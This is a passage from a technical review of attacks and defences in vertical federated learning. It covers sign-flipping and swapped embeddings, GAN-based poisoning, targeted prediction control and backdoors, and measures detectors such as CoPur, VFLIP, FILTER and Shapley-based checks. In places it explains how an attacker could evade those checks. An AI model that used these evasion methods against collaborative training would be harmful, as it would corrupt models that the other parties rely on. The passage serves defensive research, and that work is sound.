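The effect of a full reversal in training followed by honest embeddings is harder to predict. A linear model applies the same rule to inputs it has never seen, so the firm's contribution changes sign exactly, but a network may behave differently. Suppose the firm's honest embeddings are always positive, it sends them as negative numbers in training, and the network learns a unit that responds only to negative inputs. When honest embeddings arrive, the unit outputs zero. In the example above, the score would then be 1, as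 if the firm had left, and the customer would be approved. A network that multiplies the embeddings together could instead reverse the whole score, including the bank's part.

Some experiments support the idea that distortion is harmless when it is consistent. Liu, Yi and Chen found that a top model with trainable layers can learn a new mapping from a party's poisoned embeddings to the true labels, which defeats a backdoor. Their attacker therefore sends tiny random vectors for the poisoned records during training, so that the top model can't learn the mapping, and sends the poisoned embeddings only at prediction time. The backdoor then worked on NUS-WIDE, a collection of images with text tags, but still failed on MNIST. These experiments poisoned only a chosen set of records and didn't test sign flipping. The attack in *Breaking Cross-View Associations* (Tasneem, 2026) is a closer parallel.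 It swaps embeddings between groups of records during training and sends correct ones afterwards.

### An exception for linear models

For some linear models, the parties can exchange something that they all estimate in common, and then robust aggregation works again. The method rewrites the training problem in what mathematicians call its dual form. Let party $i$ hold the feature table $X_i$ and weights $w_i$, and let $z$ be the list of predictions, one per record. With squared loss and a penalty $\mu$ on large weights, training solves

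$$\min_{w,\,z}\ \tfrac12\lVert z-y\rVert^2 + \tfrac{\mu}{2}\sum_i \lVert w_i\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad z=\sum_i X_i w_i$$

The constraint couples the parties, since each prediction needs a contribution from all of them. The dual form attaches a number to each record's constraint. For this loss, the best value of that number is the prediction error, $\nu = z - y$, and the problem becomes

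$$\min_{\nu}\ \tfrac12\lVert\nu\rVert^2 + y^\top\nu + \frac{1}{2\mu}\sum_i \lVert X_i^\top\nu\rVert^2$$

Each term in the last sum uses only one party's features, and all the terms share the same unknown $\nu$. Each party can keep its own estimate of $\nu$, compare it with the other parties' estimates, and use it to calculate its weights, $w_i = -X_i^\top\nu/\mu$.

Suppose one record has the label 50, three parties hold the features 2, 3 and 6, and $\mu = 1$. The best weights are also 2, 3 and 6, so the parties contribute 4, 9 and 36, which gives a prediction of 49 and an error of −1. The median of the contributions, 9, has no useful meaning, but every honest party's estimate of the error should be −1. If the third party flips its estimate to 1, the average becomes −0.33, and the first party would set its weight to 0.67 instead of 2. The median estimate remains −1.

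In ordinary vertical training where the top model adds the embeddings, $\nu$ is half the gradient that the active party returns. The dual method therefore gives the parties several estimates of a number that they would otherwise have to trust one sender to report. It also exposes the errors to everyone, and in a two-class problem the sign of an error usually reveals the label.

The approach predates the term "federated learning". *Dictionary Learning over Distributed Models* (2014) used a dual formulation for agents that each hold a different part of one model. Yuan, Wu and Ling (2022) applied it to vertical training with Byzantine participants in *A Byzantine-Resilient Dual Subgradient Method for Vertical Federated Learning*. A subgradient generalises the slope to points where a function has a corner. Wang, Ling and colleagues (2025) used the same principle outside machine learning in *Byzantine-Resilient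 Decentralized Online Resource Allocation*, where agents each make a different decision but can still compare dual variables.

*Byzantine-robust distributed vertical learning over time-varying networks* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) removes the central server. Nodes communicate only with their neighbours, over links that change with time. The method adds a penalty on absolute values to the dual problem and combines it with robust stochastic aggregation, the idea behind RSA, so a node that reports 1,000 instead of −1 gains no more influence than one that reports 1.

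Wang, Han and colleagues prove that the points where their algorithm comes to rest are the optimal solutions of the dual problem. They also bound the remaining error for constant and shrinking step sizes. They report in their abstract that simulations confirm the method's effectiveness, but they name no attacks there, so the abstract doesn't show how well the method withstands sign flipping.

Even a perfect dual method would protect less than a robust rule does in horizontal training. It can keep the honest parties' estimates together, but it can't replace an attacker's features. In the example, the best model that the first two parties could train without the third predicts 46.4 for the record instead of 49. Each party's term in the dual problem also depends on different features, so the estimates can disagree during training, much as updates from heterogeneous clients do. If the attacker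 is the only party with the labels, no rule can recover them from the other parties.

The protection also lasts only through training. To score a new customer, the parties add up their contributions, which are again 4, 9 and 36. There is nothing to compare these contributions to, so a party that was honest until then can send −36, and the score will be −23.

Deep bottom models are another limit. *Decentralized Non-Convex Learning with Linearly Coupled Constraints* (2021) formulates vertical neural network training as a similar coupled problem, but solving the dual is guaranteed to solve the original only when the problem is convex, and neural network training is not. Robust aggregation of $\nu$ also requires an honest majority. With two parties, the usual number in practice, the median of the estimates is their average.

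## Measured damage and defences in vertical systems, 2021–2026

The dual methods protect only some linear models, so evidence for vertical neural networks has to come from experiments. Most of these study backdoors or the theft of private data. Tasneem describes untargeted corruption of vertical training as largely unexplored, and direct tests of sign flipping are even rarer. At least two groups have published tests in which a party flips the sign of its embeddings, but both assume honest training and flip signs only at inference. Tests of flipping during training are harder to find, so the best available evidence on it comes from related attacks.

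### Flipped embeddings in use

*CoPur* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) introduced a "feature-flipping attack", which is sign flipping applied to a party's embeddings. The paper deals with sensors that belong to one owner and that an intruder takes over after training, but prediction works much as it does in a vertical system.

The *Supplemental Material for CoPur* reports a test on ExtraSensory, a collection of phone and smartwatch recordings, in which ten parties each held one kind of data and together predicted whether a person was sitting. The party holding the time of day lowered accuracy from 83.5% to 69.6% by sending −10 times its embedding. The test set had only 465 records, all from one person. In a second test, four parties classified images from NUS-WIDE, and one of the two parties with text features sent −10 times its embedding. Accuracy averaged 68.4% but varied widely (±17.5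 points).

The factor of 10 may matter as much as the minus sign. In the linear model used earlier, a party that trains honestly and then sends $-s$ times its embedding raises the squared loss by

$$(1+s)^2 C$$

where $C$ is again the increase that the party would cause by leaving. A plain flip costs $4C$, while a flip with $s = 10$ costs $121C$. The next table applies the same model to yes-or-no decisions, for a party responsible for 10% of the variance in scores.

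| What the party sends | Decisions that change |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| −1 times its embedding | 20% |
| 10 times its embedding | 30% |
| −10 times its embedding | 51% |

Multiplying the embedding by ten without changing its sign alters more decisions than flipping the sign alone. Capping embeddings at the lengths observed in training would therefore prevent much of the damage, but not the damage caused by the sign flip.

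In *A Robust Detection and Correction Framework for GNN-based Vertical Federated Learning*, Yang, Fan and colleagues ran the same attack on graph neural networks, which classify each item partly by the items linked to it. They used three datasets of scientific papers linked by citations. In each, one party either flipped its embeddings or sent nothing.

| Data | Parties | No attack | Nothing sent | Flipped |
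|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2 | 80.1% | 53.0% | 20.5% |
| Cora | 4 | 79.0% | 67.3% | 42.8% |
| Cora ML | 2 | 84.9% | 53.5% | 24.9% |
| Cora ML | 4 | 84.9% | 74.0% | 46.3% |
| Pubmed | 2 | 77.8% | 60.6% | 35.0% |
| Pubmed | 4 | 77.6% | 67.1% | 52.0% |

In every row, flipping did more damage than sending nothing, as the linear model predicts when a party changes its behaviour after training. With two parties, accuracy on Pubmed fell almost to the 33% expected from guessing among three classes. The damage was smaller with four parties, each holding fewer features. Yang, Fan and colleagues define the attack with a multiplier that can be arbitrarily large, so its size may again account for part of the damage.

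Even so, sign-flipping is a crude attack. In the NUS-WIDE system, accuracy fell to 4.5% when the same party instead searched for embeddings that pushed records towards a class of its choice.

### Consistent swaps during training

Tasneem's attack swaps embeddings only during training. The malicious party first sorts its records into groups that roughly match the classes, then swaps embeddings between the groups that are furthest apart.

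Suppose the attacking party holds the left half of each handwritten digit and swaps zeros with ones during training. The top model learns to associate the left half of a zero with the label 1. When the party later sends the left half of a real zero, the model treats it as evidence for 1, while the honest party's right half is still evidence for 0.

Tasneem tested a two-party system on MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and UCI-HAR (motion-sensor recordings). One defence was an auto-encoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. A large reconstruction error suggests an unusual input.

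| Data | Accuracy after the attack | Auto-encoder's detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 42.3% | 0.4% |
| FashionMNIST | 45.7% | 1.5% |
| UCI-HAR | 65.6% | 0.7% |

The auto-encoder detected almost nothing because every swapped embedding was a real embedding of another record. Capping gradient size also had no effect.

Accuracy depended heavily on how the party chose its swaps. In a separate comparison on MNIST, accuracy was 88.71% when the party swapped individual records at random, 71.69% when it swapped randomly chosen groups, and 46.04% when it swapped the most distant groups. This order fits the earlier point that a party does most harm by being consistent in training and then changing. Swapping individual records at random mainly makes the party's embeddings uninformative, so the top model relies on the other half of the image, whereas swapping whole groups trains the model on a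 false rule.

The tables in this three-page paper give no accuracy without an attack, so readers can't calculate the loss. *A GAN-based data poisoning framework against anomaly detection in vertical federated learning* (Chen, Zan and colleagues, 2024) reports an F1 score of 0.97 on MNIST in a similar two-party system without an attack. Most of the drop on MNIST is therefore probably real, but the comparison doesn't cover the other two datasets. Tasneem's tables also give two MNIST results for what appears to be the same attack, 42.3% and 46.04%, and Tasneem doesn't explain the difference.

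The attacker also needs some labels to form the groups. It lowered MNIST accuracy to 78.2% with labels for 0.5% of records, and to 31.1% with labels for 10%. If these percentages are of the standard 60,000 training images, the attacker had 300 and 6,000 labels. A passive party might obtain a few hundred labels, but 6,000 would be much harder to get.

### Small changes learned from a stand-in model

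A passive party can't see the top model, so it can't directly calculate which changes to its data would do the most harm. In P-GAN, an attack by Chen, Zan and colleagues, the party uses its own features and a few labels to train a stand-in model that imitates the full system. It then trains a second network to alter features slightly so that they mislead the stand-in, in the hope that the altered features will also corrupt the real top model.

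In the experiments, two parties each held half of every image, and the attacker altered 20% of its records during training. As a defence, an auto-encoder on the server sorted embeddings by label and removed those it reconstructed badly. The table shows F1 scores.

| Data | No attack | P-GAN | P-GAN with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.972 | 0.824 | 0.916 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.945 | 0.809 | 0.888 |
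| CIFAR-100 | 0.725 | 0.596 | 0.642 |

The attack reduced performance by 13 to 15 points. The defence recovered about 60% of the loss on the first two datasets but only 36% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The defence became less effective as the share of altered records grew. Unlike Tasneem's swaps, P-GAN creates new inputs, which may be why an auto-encoder detected more of them.

P-GAN did more damage when the attacker held a larger part of each image. It also did more damage than two backdoor methods that Chen, Zan and colleagues compared it with, though those methods are designed to preserve accuracy on ordinary inputs.

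It is unclear how many labels P-GAN needs. Chen, Zan and colleagues describe 160 labels as a small share of the 50,000 to 60,000 records, but they also report that the stand-in classified 42.5% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly with only ten. Ten labels cover at most ten of the 100 equally common classes, so accuracy should not exceed about 10%. The counts may be labels per class. If so, 160 would mean 16,000 labelled images for CIFAR-100, about a third of the training set, and the attack would be much less practical.

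### Control over chosen predictions

A malicious party may want to get one loan approved rather than ruin the whole model. Qiu and colleagues studied such targeted attacks in two-party systems. In one attack, the party reuses its embedding of a record that the model confidently assigns to the desired class. In the other, it uses the model's predicted probabilities to search for a stronger embedding. If it can't see those probabilities, it needs some labels to train a substitute model.

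After honest training, the search succeeded almost 99% of the time in three two-class tasks (company bankruptcies, clicks on advertisements and film reviews) when the attacker held more than 30% of the features. For images, the attacker needed more than half the features to achieve considerable success on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 90% for facial expression recognition.

A party with fewer features can prepare its attack during training by adding a fixed pattern to its embeddings of 1% of the records in the desired class, so that the top model learns to rely on that pattern. With this preparation, a party holding 10% of the features achieved close to 90% success on a two-class model. On CIFAR-10, it raised the success rate of an attacker with half the features from nearly 60% to over 90%.

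These results show that a small party can control chosen predictions, mostly by sending false embeddings when the model is in use. They don't measure how far such a party could lower overall accuracy. The attacker has more control than one who only flips signs, because it can choose an embedding of any size and direction. Qiu and colleagues tried two defences, transforming the inputs and randomly ignoring some of them during training, but both gave limited protection and usually made the model less accurate.

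### What the defences compare

Every defence needs some redundancy that lets the server check one number against another. CoPur, an earlier method by the same group called *RVFR* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2021), and VFLIP, the backdoor defence by Cho and colleagues, all use redundancy between parties. *FILTER* (Hu, Chen and Wang, 2026) compares records. *Secure weighted aggregation for VFL with malicious passive parties* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) filters and weights passive parties' embeddings by distance.

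| Defence | Redundancy it relies on | Malicious parties it allows | With two parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| RVFR | Shared structure across parties, plus mostly clean records | Fewer than half | No guarantee, but it weakened one backdoor |
| CoPur | Shared structure across parties | Fewer than half of those that respond, and none in training | No general guarantee |
| VFLIP | Each party's embedding predicts the others' | Fewer than half | Can't flag anyone |
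| FILTER | Clean records with the same label | One | Worked against most backdoors tested |
| P-GAN's auto-encoder | Clean records with the same label | One of two in the tests | Partly worked |
| Distance weighting | Typical distances between embeddings | No limit given in the abstract | Depends on what it measures distance from |
| Contribution test by Yang, Fan and colleagues | Labelled validation records | One | Worked if the attacker also cheated in the test |

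### Recovering embeddings from a shared structure

RVFR and CoPur rely on the parties' features overlapping enough for their honest embeddings to follow a joint pattern. The server trains an auto-encoder on the combined embeddings to learn this pattern. For each new record, the server searches for the set of embeddings that fits the pattern and lies closest to what the parties sent. It measures closeness by summing one distance per party, much as the geometric median does, which limits the influence of any single false embedding.

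A toy example shows how this can undo a sign flip. Suppose three parties' embeddings are single numbers that always stand in the ratio 2 : 3 : 4, perhaps because all three depend on a customer's income. An honest set then has the form $(2t, 3t, 4t)$. For a customer with $t = 1$, the third party flips its sign, and the server receives 2, 3 and −4. It looks for the $t$ that minimises

$$|2 - 2t| + |3 - 3t| + |-4 - 4t|$$

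The total is 8 at $t = 1$ and 10 at $t = -1$, the value that fits the false embedding. The server chooses $t = 1$ and replaces −4 with 4. A larger multiplier doesn't help the attacker. If it sends −40, the total is 44 at $t = 1$ and 55 at the value that fits −40.

An honest majority isn't enough, however. If the ratio were 2 : 3 : 6 and the third party sent −6, the correct value would give a total of 12 and the false one 10. The server would then choose the false value and reverse both honest embeddings. The theorems therefore also require that, whenever two possible sets of honest embeddings differ, the honest parties account for more of the difference than the attackers do. CoPur can tolerate almost half of the parties being attackers only if the embeddings are highly redundant, for example if all parties hold the same ones. If two customers differ only in one party's data and that party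 sends a false embedding, the server can't use the other parties' embeddings to tell the customers apart.

With two parties, the condition can't hold for both possible attackers. Suppose the ratio is 2:3. If the first party flips its sign, the server corrects it, but if the second party flips its sign, the server changes the honest party's sign instead. In both cases, the server keeps the sign of the party whose embeddings vary more. Because embeddings have no natural scale, a malicious party could try to gain this advantage by enlarging its embeddings throughout training. Rescaling every party's embeddings to the same variance would remove the advantage but leave the two parties tied.

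CoPur assumes that training is free of attacks, which rules out such preparation. This assumption suits sensors with one owner, but Liu, Xie and colleagues, who developed CoPur, write that a malicious party in vertical federated learning would probably attack during both training and use.

RVFR covers training. The server first trains each party's bottom model separately, so a malicious party can't corrupt the gradients the others receive. The server then learns the joint pattern with an auto-encoder that tolerates some false records. Finally, it corrects the training embeddings and trains the top model on them.

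The theorem behind the second step limits the share $\beta$ of corrupted records when the pattern is linear:

$$\frac{\beta}{1-\beta} \le \frac{9}{121\,\mu r}$$

$r$ is the number of dimensions of the pattern, and $\mu$, which is at least 1, grows when a few records determine one of those dimensions. Even with $r = \mu = 1$, at most 6.9% of records can be false, and with five dimensions the limit is 1.5%. These limits may be high enough to cover a backdoor that appears in few records, but a party that flips half its embeddings at random far exceeds them.

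On NUS-WIDE with four parties, RVFR cut a backdoor's success rate from 49.3% to 3.6% and lowered ordinary accuracy by three points. With two parties, the success rate fell from 99.3% to 9.5%, even though RVFR's guarantee requires more than half the parties to be honest, which in this case means both. RVFR may have worked anyway because only a small share of records was poisoned, so the server could learn the normal pattern from the rest. These results cover one backdoor on one dataset, and Liu, Xie and colleagues did not test RVFR against sign flipping.

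CoPur has been tested against sign-flipping. The table shows accuracy when one party sends −10 times its embedding. Adversarial training, a standard alternative, trains the top model on deliberately corrupted embeddings.

| Data | No defence | Adversarial training | CoPur |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUS-WIDE, four parties | 68.4% | 80.8% | 82.1% |
| ExtraSensory, ten parties | 69.6% | 78.9% | 82.6% |

On ExtraSensory, CoPur restored most of the accuracy lost when two parties, holding the phone's accelerometer and audio data, sent nothing. It scored 80.1%, compared with 60.1% without a defence. Without an attack, CoPur scored 85.7%.

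When the attacker aimed for a particular wrong class on NUS-WIDE, accuracy fell to 8.0% with adversarial training, compared with 83.7% with CoPur. Adversarial training did almost as well as CoPur under sign-flipping, so a sign-flipping test alone would not have revealed this difference, as in horizontal training.

*RIP*, a later paper on robust collaborative inference, points out that false embeddings close to the honest pattern may escape CoPur's correction. An attacker might therefore do better by changing its embedding slightly than by multiplying it by −10.

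### Votes between parties

VFLIP uses the correlation between parties' embeddings to detect and replace suspect ones. Once the federated model is trained, the server trains an auto-encoder to predict each party's embedding from any one of the others'. When the model is in use, the server predicts each embedding from each of the others separately and counts every large error as a vote against the embedding being predicted. If the votes exceed half the number of parties, the server discards that embedding and reconstructs it from the rest.

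With two parties, VFLIP can never discard an embedding, because discarding one takes more than one vote and each embedding can receive only one. Cho and colleagues tested VFLIP with one attacker among four parties and three among eight. Discarding an attacker's embedding then took three and five votes respectively, the same as the number of honest parties. Across all tests, the average success rate of backdoors fell from 84.4% to 7.57%. Ordinary accuracy fell by two to three percentage points with one attacker and by three to six with three.

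Detecting sign flips by vote again depends on strong correlation between the parties. Suppose each embedding is a single, normally distributed number, and a party votes against an embedding when its error is more than two standard deviations above the average, the threshold Cho and colleagues used for most datasets. If the correlation between two parties is 0.9, one party votes against the other's flipped embedding 64% of the time. If the correlation is 0.3, it does so only 9% of the time, compared with 4.5% for honest embeddings. Real embeddings have more dimensions, which could make flips easier to detect.

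An attacker could try to make its manipulated inputs look normal by including them in the auto-encoder's training data. When Cho and colleagues tested this with backdoors, VFLIP became slightly less effective, but the backdoor became much weaker because its trigger no longer appeared only with the target class. Sign flipping involves a similar trade-off. If a party flips signs at random during training, later flips look normal to the auto-encoder, but the top model also learns to ignore that party.

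### Checks across records

Defences that compare records can work with two parties because they don't need a majority of parties. FILTER assumes that one party poisons a small share of the records and that the server can learn from the rest. It starts late in training, at epoch 85 of 100 in the main tests, and uses two signs of a backdoor:

- Some attackers replace many embeddings with nearly the same vector, so the server looks for embeddings with the same label that are unusually close together.
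- A top model with a backdoor fits poisoned records unusually well, so the server trains a second top model, starting with records on which the first has a high loss. Records that the first model fits much better than the second are suspicious.

In a two-party system on CIFAR-10, FILTER lowered the success rates of four backdoors from 73–94% to 0–23%, while ordinary accuracy fell by one to three points. FILTER was less effective in some other tests; on CINIC-10, a larger image collection, one backdoor still succeeded 32% of the time. Hu and colleagues also tested four and eight parties, always with a single attacker, and poisoned only 3% of the data.

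FILTER would probably not help against sign flipping. Randomly flipped embeddings make the correct label harder to predict, so those records should tend to have a high loss. The server would then favour them when it starts training the second model, which is supposed to be clean. If a party flips all its embeddings, the server has no clean records from that party to learn from.

The scheme by Zhang, Wang and colleagues is harder to judge from its published abstract. The server calculates a maximum distance and filters out embeddings beyond it. It also adapts the weights for long-tailed data, in which some classes are rare. Without this adjustment, a distance limit could discard honest embeddings of rare classes, much as robust rules in horizontal training discard the updates of unusual clients. The abstract reports accuracy about 5–10% higher than recent related methods but doesn't state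 how many parties took part or how many were malicious.

Whether the scheme can work with two parties depends on what the server measures distance from. If it compares the two parties with each other, the distance is the same for both, so Yang, Fan and colleagues' adaptation of Krum, which discards the party furthest from the rest, has no basis for choosing between them. The adaptation raised accuracy on Cora under sign flipping only from 20.5% to 28.0%. If the server instead compares an embedding with the same party's other embeddings for that label, it can detect occasional flips even with two parties. It would not detect a party that had always flipped its signs, because that party's embeddings would be close to one another.

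### Checks against labels and replayed training

Yang, Fan and colleagues use labelled validation records so that they do not need a majority. After training and before the model is used, the server asks all parties for embeddings of these records. It then measures each party's contribution with the Shapley value, a game-theory method that averages how much a party adds to every possible combination of the others.

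Suppose two parties are scored on one validation record. The honest party's embedding alone gives the correct class, but the attacker's flipped embedding gives a wrong answer, both alone and combined with the honest one. The honest party adds 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.5. The attacker adds 0 when it comes first and −1 when it comes second, so its value is −0.5. The server sums each party's values over all validation records and treats the party with the lowest total as malicious.

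The detection method identified the sign-flipping party in every case tested, including with two parties. The server then replaced each of the attacker's embeddings with an earlier one, from the training record whose honest embeddings were most similar. On Cora with two parties, this raised accuracy from 20.5% to 70.8%, compared with 53.0% when the server discarded the attacker's embeddings without replacing them.

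The server always replaces the embeddings of the party with the lowest total, even when every party is honest. Without an attack, this reduced accuracy on two-party Cora from 80.1% to 70.9%. An attacker that recognises the test can evade it by sending honest embeddings until the test is over and flipping them later. Parties must also be honest during training, because the replacement embeddings come from that phase.

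In *Aegis*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) instead check the computation itself. Their system records the messages that pass through a trusted gateway and can later rerun the training job with the same data, code and random numbers. This needs no majority, so the number of parties doesn't matter. A flipped embedding should differ from the one the rerun produces, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report that their system does not detect model poisoning. A party could also supply false features from the start, which would produce the same false embeddings in the rerun. The verifier must store the parties' training data and be able to decrypt their messages, which gives up much of the privacy that vertical training offers.
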